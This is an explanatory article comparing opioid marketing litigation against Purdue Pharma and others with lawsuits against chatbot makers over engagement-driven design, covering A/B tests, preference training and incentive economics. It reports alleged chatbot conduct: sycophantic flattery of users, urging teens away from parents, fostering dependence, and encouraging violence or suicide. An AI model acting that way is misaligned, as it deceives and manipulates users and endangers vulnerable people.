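# What opioid marketing litigation can teach about AI products designed for engagement

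## The opioid cases and the AI products compared with them

Since the early 2000s, US states, counties, cities, tribes and private citizens have filed thousands of lawsuits against the companies that made, shipped and sold opioid painkillers. Opioids, which include morphine, heroin and fentanyl, relieve pain but can cause addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had marketed these drugs deceptively and ignored signs of abuse. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, Associated Press, 2026) puts the resulting settlements at more than $50 billion and links the opioid epidemic to more than 900,000 US deaths since 1999, counting both illegal and prescribed opioids. The suits also forced companies to hand over millions of internal records. The AI products compared with opioids are chatbots whose makers stand to earn more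 revenue or look better to investors when people use them more.

### OxyContin and how Purdue sold it

OxyContin is a tablet of oxycodone, an opioid about twice as potent as morphine. Purdue Pharma, a Connecticut company owned by members of the Sackler family, made the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1995 for moderate-to-severe pain lasting more than a few days, and sales began in 1996. The tablet released its oxycodone over 12 hours, so a patient needed only two a day. Slow release also allowed each tablet to hold more oxycodone than older pills did, and anyone who crushed it or dissolved it in water got the whole dose at once. FDA officials told Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), that they had expected slow release to make the drug less attractive to abusers, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), GAO's report on OxyContin's marketing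 and abuse. The original label also stated this expectation. In July 2001 the FDA added its strongest form of warning, a black box stating that OxyContin's potential for abuse was similar to morphine's.

US law places oxycodone in schedule II, the strictest class for drugs with an accepted medical use. Patients need a new prescription for every supply, so a company that wants to sell more has to persuade doctors. Purdue marketed OxyContin to many doctors besides cancer and pain specialists. By 2003, primary care physicians made up nearly half of all OxyContin prescribers. Between 1997 and 2002, annual OxyContin prescriptions for cancer pain rose from about 250,000 to just over 1 million, while those for other pain rose from about 670,000 to about 6.2 million.

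The main marketing method was detailing, the industry's term for sales visits to doctors, which Steinman, Harper and colleagues (2007) describe as common. Each Purdue representative had a territory and a list of roughly 105 to 140 physicians who already prescribed opioids or might start. The company expected each representative to make about 35 visits a week, enough to see each doctor every three or four weeks. In 1996 Purdue had 318 sales representative positions, and a partner company, Abbott Laboratories, supplied at least 300 more representatives. By 2000 Purdue had 671 positions of its own, and its representatives' call lists together included 70,500 to 94,000 physicians.

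Purdue paid its sales representatives bonuses that depended on meeting a sales quota for their territory. In 2001 the average representative earned a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500, and the largest bonus was nearly $240,000. As OxyContin sales grew, the bonus formula raised the quota a representative had to meet for the same base bonus. Purdue also had detailed reports on what individual physicians prescribed. GAO found that Purdue used these reports in marketing from the start but did not begin searching them for patterns that might point to improper promotion or abuse until October 2002.

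Besides the visits, Purdue held more than 40 training conferences for speakers, usually at resorts, and paid for travel and lodging. It also handed out coupons for a free first prescription, and patients redeemed about 34,000 of them. The FDA had limited means of checking any of this. Companies had to submit promotional material when they first used it but generally did not need approval beforehand. The agency received about 34,000 pieces of material in 2001, and in 2002 it had 39 staff positions to oversee advertising for every prescription drug in the country.

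OxyContin sales rose from $44.8 million in 1996 to $981.6 million in 2000, according to GAO. Other accounts often give $48 million and $1.1 billion. Sales grew more than twentyfold by either set of figures. By 2001, the drug brought in 90 percent of Purdue's prescription revenue.

### The litigation and the end of Purdue

Patients brought many of the early suits. By October 2003 Purdue counted more than 300 pending cases, and plaintiffs tended to lose those that reached a ruling. A patient had to prove that the company's conduct had caused the injury, and a doctor's independent judgement or the patient's own misuse could break the causal link. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al.* (2007), the federal judge James P. Jones noted that courts had consistently found plaintiffs unable to show causation.

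Jones presided over the first criminal case. In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding, which in drug law means selling a product under false or misleading claims. It admitted that between late 1995 and mid-2001 some of its supervisors and employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less subject to abuse than other pain medicines. Three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. They and the company agreed to pay a total of $634.5 million, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia.

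Over the following decade governments became the main plaintiffs. In December 2017 a panel of federal judges sent the opioid suits then pending in federal courts to one judge, Dan Polster, in Cleveland, Ohio. In this arrangement, called multidistrict litigation, a single judge supervises the exchange of evidence and makes preliminary rulings for all the cases, and a few go to trial early as tests. The Cleveland proceeding grew to more than 3,000 suits. State attorneys general pursued their own cases in state courts. In June 2018 Massachusetts became the first state to sue members of the Sackler family, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *$7.4 Billion Settlement With Purdue Pharma And Sackler Family Goes Into Effect* (2026).

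Many of these governments relied on public nuisance, a doctrine about unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole public. It was traditionally used against people who blocked a road or polluted a river. A government that wins can make the defendant pay to abate the nuisance, which in the opioid cases meant paying for treatment and prevention. It does not have to trace each overdose to a particular sales visit. Courts disagreed about whether the doctrine applied to the opioid cases. An Oklahoma judge applied it to Johnson & Johnson in 2019 and ordered the company to pay $572 million, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and selling of a lawful product.

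Most defendants settled. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5 billion nationwide, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*, a 2025 paper on the company's marketing. The three largest drug wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion, and the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart later agreed to pay more than $13 billion combined. Several manufacturers filed for bankruptcy because of the claims: Insys and Purdue in 2019, Mallinckrodt in 2020 and Endo in 2022.

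In November 2020, during a bankruptcy that lasted almost seven years, Purdue pleaded guilty to three federal felonies. It admitted misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled drugs, about its efforts to keep its opioids off the illegal market, while continuing to market to more than 100 health care providers whom it had good reason to suspect. It also admitted paying two doctors to prescribe more and paying a health records company to steer prescriptions. The penalties totaled about $8.3 billion, made up of a $3.544 billion fine, a $2 billion forfeiture and a $2.8 billion civil claim. But the federal government agreed to collect only $225 million, Mulvihill reported, in exchange for a separate settlement between Purdue and the states, local governments, tribes and other claimants.

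The first version of that settlement would have shielded the Sacklers from opioid lawsuits, even those brought by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not allow such a shield. After a year of mediation, a new plan required the family to pay more and protected them only against claimants who consent. A bankruptcy judge confirmed the plan in November 2025. On 28 April 2026 a federal court sentenced Purdue on its 2020 plea, and the plan took effect on 1 May. *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, published by Purdue's law firm, Davis Polk, gives the plan's history.

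Purdue has therefore ceased to exist. Its business passed to Knoa Pharma, which is owned by a non-profit foundation. Knoa may not market opioids and works under an independent monitor. Knoa Pharma (2026) named Michael Goettler chief executive from 6 July. The settlement is worth about $7.4 billion. The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion of it on the first day, and their next instalment, about $500 million, is due in May 2027, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026). Most of the money goes to governments. Up to $865 million goes to individual victims, though about 40 percent of their claims had failed by the time the plan took effect, according to a Reuters story published by NTD as *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* (2026).

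### Discovery, and what each kind of legal record proves

The records came out through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents, including emails, budgets, training slides and sales data. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. Discovery doesn't itself make documents public, and judges often issue protective orders that keep company papers confidential. Outsiders then see them only if a lawyer uses them in open court, a judge unseals them or a settlement requires their release. Purdue and the Sacklers agreed in their settlement to publish more than 30 million documents.

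Even an authentic document needs careful reading, because the lawyers who submitted it to a court chose it from a much larger set to help their side.

The other papers that a case generates differ a good deal in what they establish:

- A complaint opens a civil suit and sets out what the plaintiff alleges. Nobody has tested it yet. It may quote real documents, but the selection and the interpretation belong to the plaintiff.
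- In a guilty plea the defendant admits a crime, and a federal judge may accept the plea only if the facts on record support it. That makes it strong evidence of the conduct it describes and weak evidence of anything else, since prosecutors and defendants negotiate the wording.
- A verdict is a jury's decision after both sides have presented evidence and questioned each other's witnesses. In a trial without a jury the judge makes the findings. Civil cases generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, and an appeal court can still overturn the outcome on a point of law, as happened in Oklahoma.
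- A settlement is a bargain to end a case. Companies commonly pay without admitting anything, because a trial is expensive and might end worse. When a court enters the terms as its own order, the result is a consent judgment, which the court can enforce. That adds force to the promises but no finding about the past.

Purdue's pleas show how much these distinctions can matter. In 2007 the company agreed that the facts in the charge were true. The three executives agreed only that the court could accept those facts in support of their pleas. They did not admit that they had known of them, and the government did not charge them with knowledge. Jones called the question of prison "a close one" and decided against it because the government had offered no proof that they knew. In 2020 Purdue admitted crimes and settled civil claims at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice cautioned in its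 announcement, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, that apart from the company's criminal admissions, the settled claims "are allegations only".

### How chatbot companies earn money

The AI products compared here are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast quantities of text to produce plausible continuations of a given text. People use general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for work, study, advice and conversation. Companies offer companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or fictional characters with whom the user has a continuing relationship. These products usually give the character a name and a personality, and many store details from earlier conversations to refer back to. Families of some users have sued makers of both kinds of product.

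These companies earn money in several ways, and heavier use affects each differently. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a better model or higher limits. An extra hour of conversation brings in no more money that month and adds to the company's computing costs, but the company gains if the subscriber renews. Advertising revenue tends to rise with time and visits, because each additional session is another chance to show an advertisement. Usage fees apply mainly to businesses and programmers, who build the model into their own products and pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Some companion apps also sell extras inside the conversation, such as pictures or voice calls.

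Many AI companies have spent far more than they earned and have covered the difference by selling shares to investors. Those investors are paying for future profits, and growth in the number of regular users is among the easiest signs of them to read. Free users who bring in no revenue today can therefore still raise the price at which the company next sells shares.

### Engagement, experiments and preference training

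Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it in minutes, messages sent or days active. Another common measure is the number of people who use the product on an average day divided by the number who use it at least once in a month. A result of 0.5 means that the average monthly user uses it on about half of all days. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. If 1,000 people try a chatbot on Monday and 400 of them use it again the following Monday, its seven-day retention is 40 percent. Neither measure distinguishes someone who returns each evening to practise Spanish from someone who returns each evening because they cannot stop.

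Companies use such numbers to choose between versions of a product, usually through an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each user to the existing version or a changed one, then compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would normally produce can be attributed to the change. Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and seven-day retention is 40.0 percent with the old version and 40.6 percent with the new one. Chance typically produces a gap of about 0.2 percentage points between groups of that size, so most product teams would treat the 0.6-point gap as real.

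The change under test might be a button, a reminder on the user's phone, the standing instructions that set the chatbot's tone, or a whole new model. Which version the company releases depends on the measure it has chosen. A team that judges by retention will release the version that scored 40.6. The team may also set limits for new versions on other measures, such as complaints or harmful replies, but an A/B test can detect harm only if the team has chosen to measure it.

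Preference training changes the model itself. A newly built language model can continue a text in many styles, most of them of little use in conversation. To shape its style, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same question and asks people which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. In the usual formula, if answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent. The developer then adjusts the chatbot in many small steps to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

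The chatbot learns whatever traits the judges tended to reward, such as length, confidence, warmth, or praise for the question, whether or not anyone intended it to. One possible result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic chatbot might tell a user that a weak business plan is excellent, or drop a correct answer because the user objected. If judges choose the flattering answer even slightly more often than its quality warrants, the reward model will learn to score flattery higher.

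Preference training does not require engagement data, and a company can run A/B tests without retraining a model. But a company can combine preference training with data from its product. It can collect preferences from its own users, for instance through the thumbs-up button under a reply, or train several versions of a model and release the one with the best retention in an A/B test. A developer can also go further and train a reward model to predict whether the user will keep talking, which makes engagement the score that the chatbot learns to raise.

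## The case that AI companies face the same pressure

People who compare chatbots with opioids need not claim that anyone at an AI company wants to hurt users. Their argument starts from ordinary business incentives and has four premises:

1. A chatbot company's revenue, or its value to investors, rises with use.
2. Some of the heaviest use is harmful.
3. The company rewards its staff, and trains its models, on measures that do not separate harmful use from other use.
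4. Users and the people around them bear most of the cost of the harm.

If all four hold, use of the product gradually becomes more harmful without anyone intending it. A change that raises retention passes its A/B test and goes to every user, even if some of the people it retained would have been better off leaving.

Purdue's business had all four features. Suspect prescribers increased its revenue and its representatives' bonuses, while patients, families and governments bore the harm from addiction and overdoses.

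### How use becomes revenue, and who pays for the harm

Flat subscription fees fit the first premise awkwardly because they don't rise with use. But the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes three other ways the company benefits financially from long conversations. They supply training data, lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions, and raise the company's market value, which Florida puts at over $850 billion, up from about $17 billion less than four years earlier. As an example, Florida cites Allan Brooks, who spent weeks discussing a supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. The chatbot allegedly told him that he would need the paid version to work his theory out fully, and he upgraded at once. His case shows that long conversations can lead to upgrades, but not how much revenue OpenAI gets from them. The effect on market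 value probably matters more. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

Florida relies on published research for the second premise. In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, participants who spent more time per day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence on chatbots. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Researchers at Drexel University read teenagers' online posts about their own overuse of chatbots and found all six signs that psychologists use to describe behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and tolerance (needing more of something to get the same effect). Teenagers who post about overuse aren't typical of teenagers who use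 chatbots, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But the premise requires only that some heavy use be harmful, and the evidence for that is reasonable.

The fourth premise is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the company whose decisions produce it. Idaho, one of eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, wrote that the company's revenues "have come at great cost to the public", as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A company would bear some of this cost if harmed users left, but users who have become dependent are the least likely to leave. Lawsuits can also shift the cost back to the company, so the fourth premise becomes less true if plaintiffs win often enough.

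### Why a bonus for engagement can reduce work on safety

The third premise needs more explanation, since a company can reward engagement and still employ people who care about safety. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem of an employee with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose the employee's pay is a + b·x. Here a is a fixed salary, x is the measured output and b is the bonus for each unit of it. At a chatbot company x might be retention. Let e be the employee's effort on engagement and s her effort on safety, which nobody measures, and let x simply equal e. She also cares about safety for its own sake, and each unit of safety effort is worth 6 to her. Effort is tiring, and the two kinds compete for the same working week, so the total cost of effort to her is ½e² + ½s²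 + ½es. The last term makes each task costlier the more she does of the other. She therefore chooses e and s to make this as large as possible:

a + b·e + 6s − ½e² − ½s² − ½es

At the best levels of effort, one more unit of either kind brings in exactly what it costs. For engagement that means b = e + ½s, and for safety it means 6 = s + ½e. Solving these gives e = (4b − 12)/3 and s = (24 − 2b)/3, for b between 3 and 12.

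| Bonus per unit (b) | Engagement effort (e) | Safety effort (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

When the bonus rises from 6 to 9, her engagement effort doubles and her safety effort halves, even though she cares about safety as much as before. Her total effort and retention both rise, so a manager who looks only at retention sees an improvement. Raising her salary would not help, because salary appears in neither equation.

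This result depends on the term ½es. Without it, safety effort would stay at 6 whatever the bonus. If its sign were reversed, so that safety work made engagement easier to achieve, a larger bonus would raise effort on both. That could happen if users stayed with a chatbot because they had found it trustworthy. The argument therefore requires that engagement and safety compete inside AI companies at least some of the time, which is a factual question. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a weak bonus or a plain salary can work better than a strong bonus when tasks compete and the employer can't measure an important one.

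Purdue's sales representatives had a strong financial incentive to sell opioids, with bonuses that on average exceeded their salaries in 2001. No comparable figures support the claim that OpenAI faces the same pressure. Florida's account of engagement draws on research, press reports and users' conversations, none of which shows how OpenAI pays or promotes its staff.

Preference training can involve a similar trade-off, between raters' approval and accuracy, although a language model has no working week to divide. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That is weak evidence of sycophancy, since users are often right. Brooks's conversations are better evidence because he had discovered nothing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found from the logs that ChatGPT agreed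 with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. But these are one man's conversations, and they don't show whether the flattery came from a pursuit of engagement or from raters who liked praise.

### What the lawsuits allege

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and its complaint contains the fullest version of the engagement argument. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users "hooked into conversations by any means, regardless of truth". The alleged methods include flattery, reluctance to say no, first-person language that imitates emotion, suggestions for continuing the conversation, and a memory of earlier chats that was on by default. The ten counts include gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Many of the opioid suits also relied on public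 nuisance. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. As part of the explanation, the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends.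 The suits also cover matters that have little to do with engagement, such as children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

Families and users make similar allegations in individual cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* that ChatGPT worked to displace his ties with his family "in the pursuit of deeper engagement". Rita Chesterton began by asking ChatGPT whether she might be autistic and ended up talking to it day and night, according to the suit described in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. She says she repeatedly asked it to stop ending its replies with follow-up questions, but it kept going back to them. This allegation is unusually easy to check because the conversation logs would show her requests and ChatGPT's replies.

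Other companies face similar claims. Earlier in 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over a chatbot when it sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. Kentucky alleges that the company designed its characters to elicit emotional attachment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Another suit, *Gavalas v. Google*, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged a man to plan a mass attack and then to kill himself.

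In *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), Hayden Miller, a litigation partner at Brown Rudnick, starts with the Gavalas case and compares how litigation grows. In 2012 doctors were writing about 81 opioid prescriptions for every 100 Americans, group lawsuits against manufacturers kept failing, and prosecutors pursued individual doctors and dealers. Federal support was strong enough that the DEA approved a record oxycodone quota of nearly 154 million grams in 2013. The federal proceeding in Cleveland began with only 64 cases in 2017. Miller warns AI companies that broad adoption and government favour did not protect the opioid industry. The article doesn't discuss engagement, so it supports a forecast about lawsuits but neither strengthens nor weakens the four premises.

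Most of the complaints make stronger claims than the premises do. Drift requires no intent, but Florida says of ChatGPT's tendency to prolong conversations, "This is purposeful." To prove purpose, a plaintiff would need to find out what people at OpenAI wanted or knew. So far Florida pleads most of this "upon information and belief", the standard phrase for allegations made without first-hand knowledge. Records that could settle the question may exist. eWeek reported that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 on behalf of 42 states, asking among other things how it keeps users engaged and handles sycophancy.

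### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI's public replies have mostly been about safeguards. After the October suits, it pointed to age-specific protections that it called "industry-leading", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. The company also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The break reminders are the most relevant to the engagement claim, since a company that wanted only more time from its users would have little reason to add them. But their existence doesn't show how much they reduce use. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the teen protections did not work as intended. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys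 General* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was cooperating with the 42-state investigation and took the concerns seriously.

OpenAI has raised arguments in court about duty and about causation, the issue on which patients' early suits against Purdue usually failed. Vandana Joshi's husband was one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and her suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

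### What courts have decided about chatbots

The leading ruling came in a suit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide, and she alleged that he had become addicted to the Character.AI app. The defendants asked federal judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy.

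In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of product liability claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This distinction helps the engagement argument because a plaintiff can challenge the decision to build an app that imitates a lover, or keeps a child talking, without asking the court to punish particular sentences. Conway also said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press story carried by the Free Speech Center, though she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive it. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed the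 claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also considered the opposite possibility, that lawsuits might extinguish the industry. No jury heard Garcia's evidence. The defendants settled her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas in January 2026, and the terms were not immediately available, according to a CNN report carried by ABC17 News. The settlements show little more than that the defendants preferred paying or promising something to continuing to litigate.

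Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Purdue filed because of the claims against it, but the causes of Character Technologies' bankruptcy are less clear. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company, which had more than $50 million in debt, attributed its failure to high development costs.

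As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for harm to a user. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone in June. There were dozens by October.

### The social media verdicts

Social media companies, rather than AI companies, have faced trials over engagement-driven design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars in damages. That month Meta also lost a case in New Mexico over its failure to protect children from predators, and the verdict required it to pay $375 million. The Los Angeles verdict is more relevant to engagement because the New Mexico case concerned child safety and what Meta told users about it.

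The psychiatrist Allen Frances and the lawyer Dov Grunschlag use these verdicts to connect opioids with AI in *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Grunschlag says that tobacco and opioids are addictive by nature, whereas the plaintiffs claim that social media is addictive by design, through features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. If a jury accepts that a company can be responsible for making software habit-forming, it matters less that no drug is involved, and a chatbot's follow-up questions start to look like another such feature. Grunschlag adds that using social media is not the same as talking to an AI. The private firm representing Kentucky against Character Technologies also had a lead role in both the opioid and the social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Government.

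On 9 June 2026 the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta and YouTube had relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", as quoted in Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Meta said it expected to win on appeal, but by August it had settled the claims of nearly every state.

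The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner expects Section 230 to help AI companies less than it helps Meta, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. The First Amendment may help AI companies more than it helps Meta. A feed's endless scrolling is fairly easy to separate from the posts it shows, but a chatbot's flattery is in the words themselves. A court that follows Conway's distinction would have to decide whether a chatbot's tendency to flatter is part of the app's design or part of the expression within it.

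## The case that the comparison misleads

Even if AI companies want people to use chatbots more, opioids may be a poor guide to what will follow. The two products harm people in different ways and reach them in different ways, and heavy use can cost a chatbot company money. One opioid safety measure also seems to have caused many deaths, which is a reason to be careful about restricting chatbots.

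### Dependence, overdose and the word "addiction"

Opioids cause physical dependence and fatal overdoses. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) reports that US deaths from opioid overdoses rose from 8,050 in 1999 to 80,411 in 2021. People can't overdose on a chatbot, and those who give one up may be miserable but won't have the vomiting and cramps of opioid withdrawal. The comparison misleads anyone who takes it to predict harm of this kind or on this scale.

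Researchers also dispute whether heavy use of technology should count as addiction. In its 2013 diagnostic manual, the American Psychiatric Association recognised gambling as the only behavioural addiction and listed internet gaming as a condition needing more study. The World Health Organization later recognised gaming disorder, but neither body recognises an addiction to chatbots. Sceptics object that if researchers take a questionnaire written for drug users and change "heroin" to "phone", anyone with an absorbing hobby will score as addicted. Much of the evidence about chatbots also comes from people who chose to write about themselves online. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examines whether behavioural addiction is linked to the roles that AI companions play, using 8,207 interactions from Reddit forums. In two thirds of them, the companion's role is "friend" or "romantic partner". People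 who post about an AI partner are probably more attached to it than most users are.

The argument about business incentives works without the word "addiction". Someone who loses sleep, savings or friends to a chatbot is worse off whatever psychiatrists call the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The link may not be causal, but it doesn't depend on any diagnosis.

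The difference in physical harm still greatly affects what evidence is available. Economists could study opioid deaths because US death certificates list the drugs involved, with separate codes for heroin, prescription opioids such as oxycodone, and synthetic ones such as fentanyl. No code records that a chatbot contributed to a death. In the Raine and Setzer cases, the chatbot allegedly caused harm by influencing a teenager's beliefs and decisions, so a court would have to ask what he would have done without it. Even if engagement-driven design did serious harm, researchers would struggle to measure it.

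### Doctors as intermediaries

Purdue sold OxyContin by persuading doctors, and patients in pain had little way to check what sales representatives had told their doctors. Chatbot users need nobody's permission and often pay nothing to start. They can read each answer, try a competitor's product and stop whenever they like. On this view, Purdue misled the doctors whom patients trusted to choose for them, whereas a chatbot company has only made something people want.

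That describes the patients better than it describes everyone OxyContin harmed. Many people took the drug without a prescription, or only for the feeling it gave them, with no doctor choosing for them. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, by Alpert, Powell and Pacula, calls it one of the most widely abused opioids.

A chatbot can also be both the product and the adviser. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of its 2025 usage study, reported that 49 percent of messages were requests for information or advice and concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of participants' own conversations, similarly found that people mostly treated it as an assistant or adviser. Allan Brooks relied on ChatGPT's judgement of his mathematics much as a patient relies on a doctor's, but ChatGPT belonged to the company selling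 him the subscription. The absence of a doctor therefore removes a safeguard as well as a route for deceptive marketing. Losing that safeguard may matter more to a lonely 14-year-old than to an adult with sceptical friends.

The lawsuits also differ because a chatbot company can't point to a doctor's decision, as Purdue could in the early patients' suits, though it can point to the user's own choices.

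### What heavy use is worth to the company

Heavy use may simply mean that a product is useful, as when people return often to a good dictionary. And when a subscriber pays a flat fee, each additional conversation adds to the company's computing costs.

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, is OpenAI's fullest public statement of this position. OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It introduced break reminders for long sessions the same day. It also admitted that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and said it had withdrawn the update and changed how it used feedback.

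But OpenAI added that it tracks how regularly users come back each day, week or month, and treats this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. This measure is called retention, and a company that charges a flat fee still has an incentive to raise it. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 25 cents. A subscriber who renews each month with probability r stays for 1/(1 − r) months on average. The figures below are invented to show how the incentive works.

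| Hours a month | Computing cost a month | Chance of renewing | Average months | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.50 | 90% | 10 | $175 |
| 30 | $7.50 | 95% | 20 | $250 |
| 60 | $15.00 | 95% | 20 | $100 |

The company gains if a 10-hour user forms a habit that makes her more likely to renew, but loses if the habit then grows to 60 hours. So the objection applies to very long use but not to regular use. It is even weaker when advertisements pay for the service. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, after it published the statement.

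OpenAI infers from return visits that people find its product useful. That is often correct, but someone who cannot stop using a product also returns daily. OpenAI's statement leaves out what its teams must achieve to get a new version released or to earn a promotion. It does show that by August 2025 the company knew the difference between holding people's attention and helping them.

### How much chatbot use is companionship

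If most people use chatbots for homework and emails, worries about lonely users may concern only a small group. OpenAI's own data support this. For the 2025 study, the company had a language model sort ChatGPT messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages in each conversation as context. Practical guidance, writing and information seeking made up more than three quarters of the messages, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent. A broader category called "Expressing", which includes reflection, exploration and play, made up 11 percent.

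Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found something similar. It classed 2.9 percent of conversations as "affective", meaning that people wanted emotional support, advice or company. Companionship and role-play together accounted for less than 0.5 percent. The more recent *Bowling with ChatGPT* also found that participants treated ChatGPT as a companion less often than as an assistant or adviser, but the companion role grew gradually during the study. Many of those conversations were about mental health.

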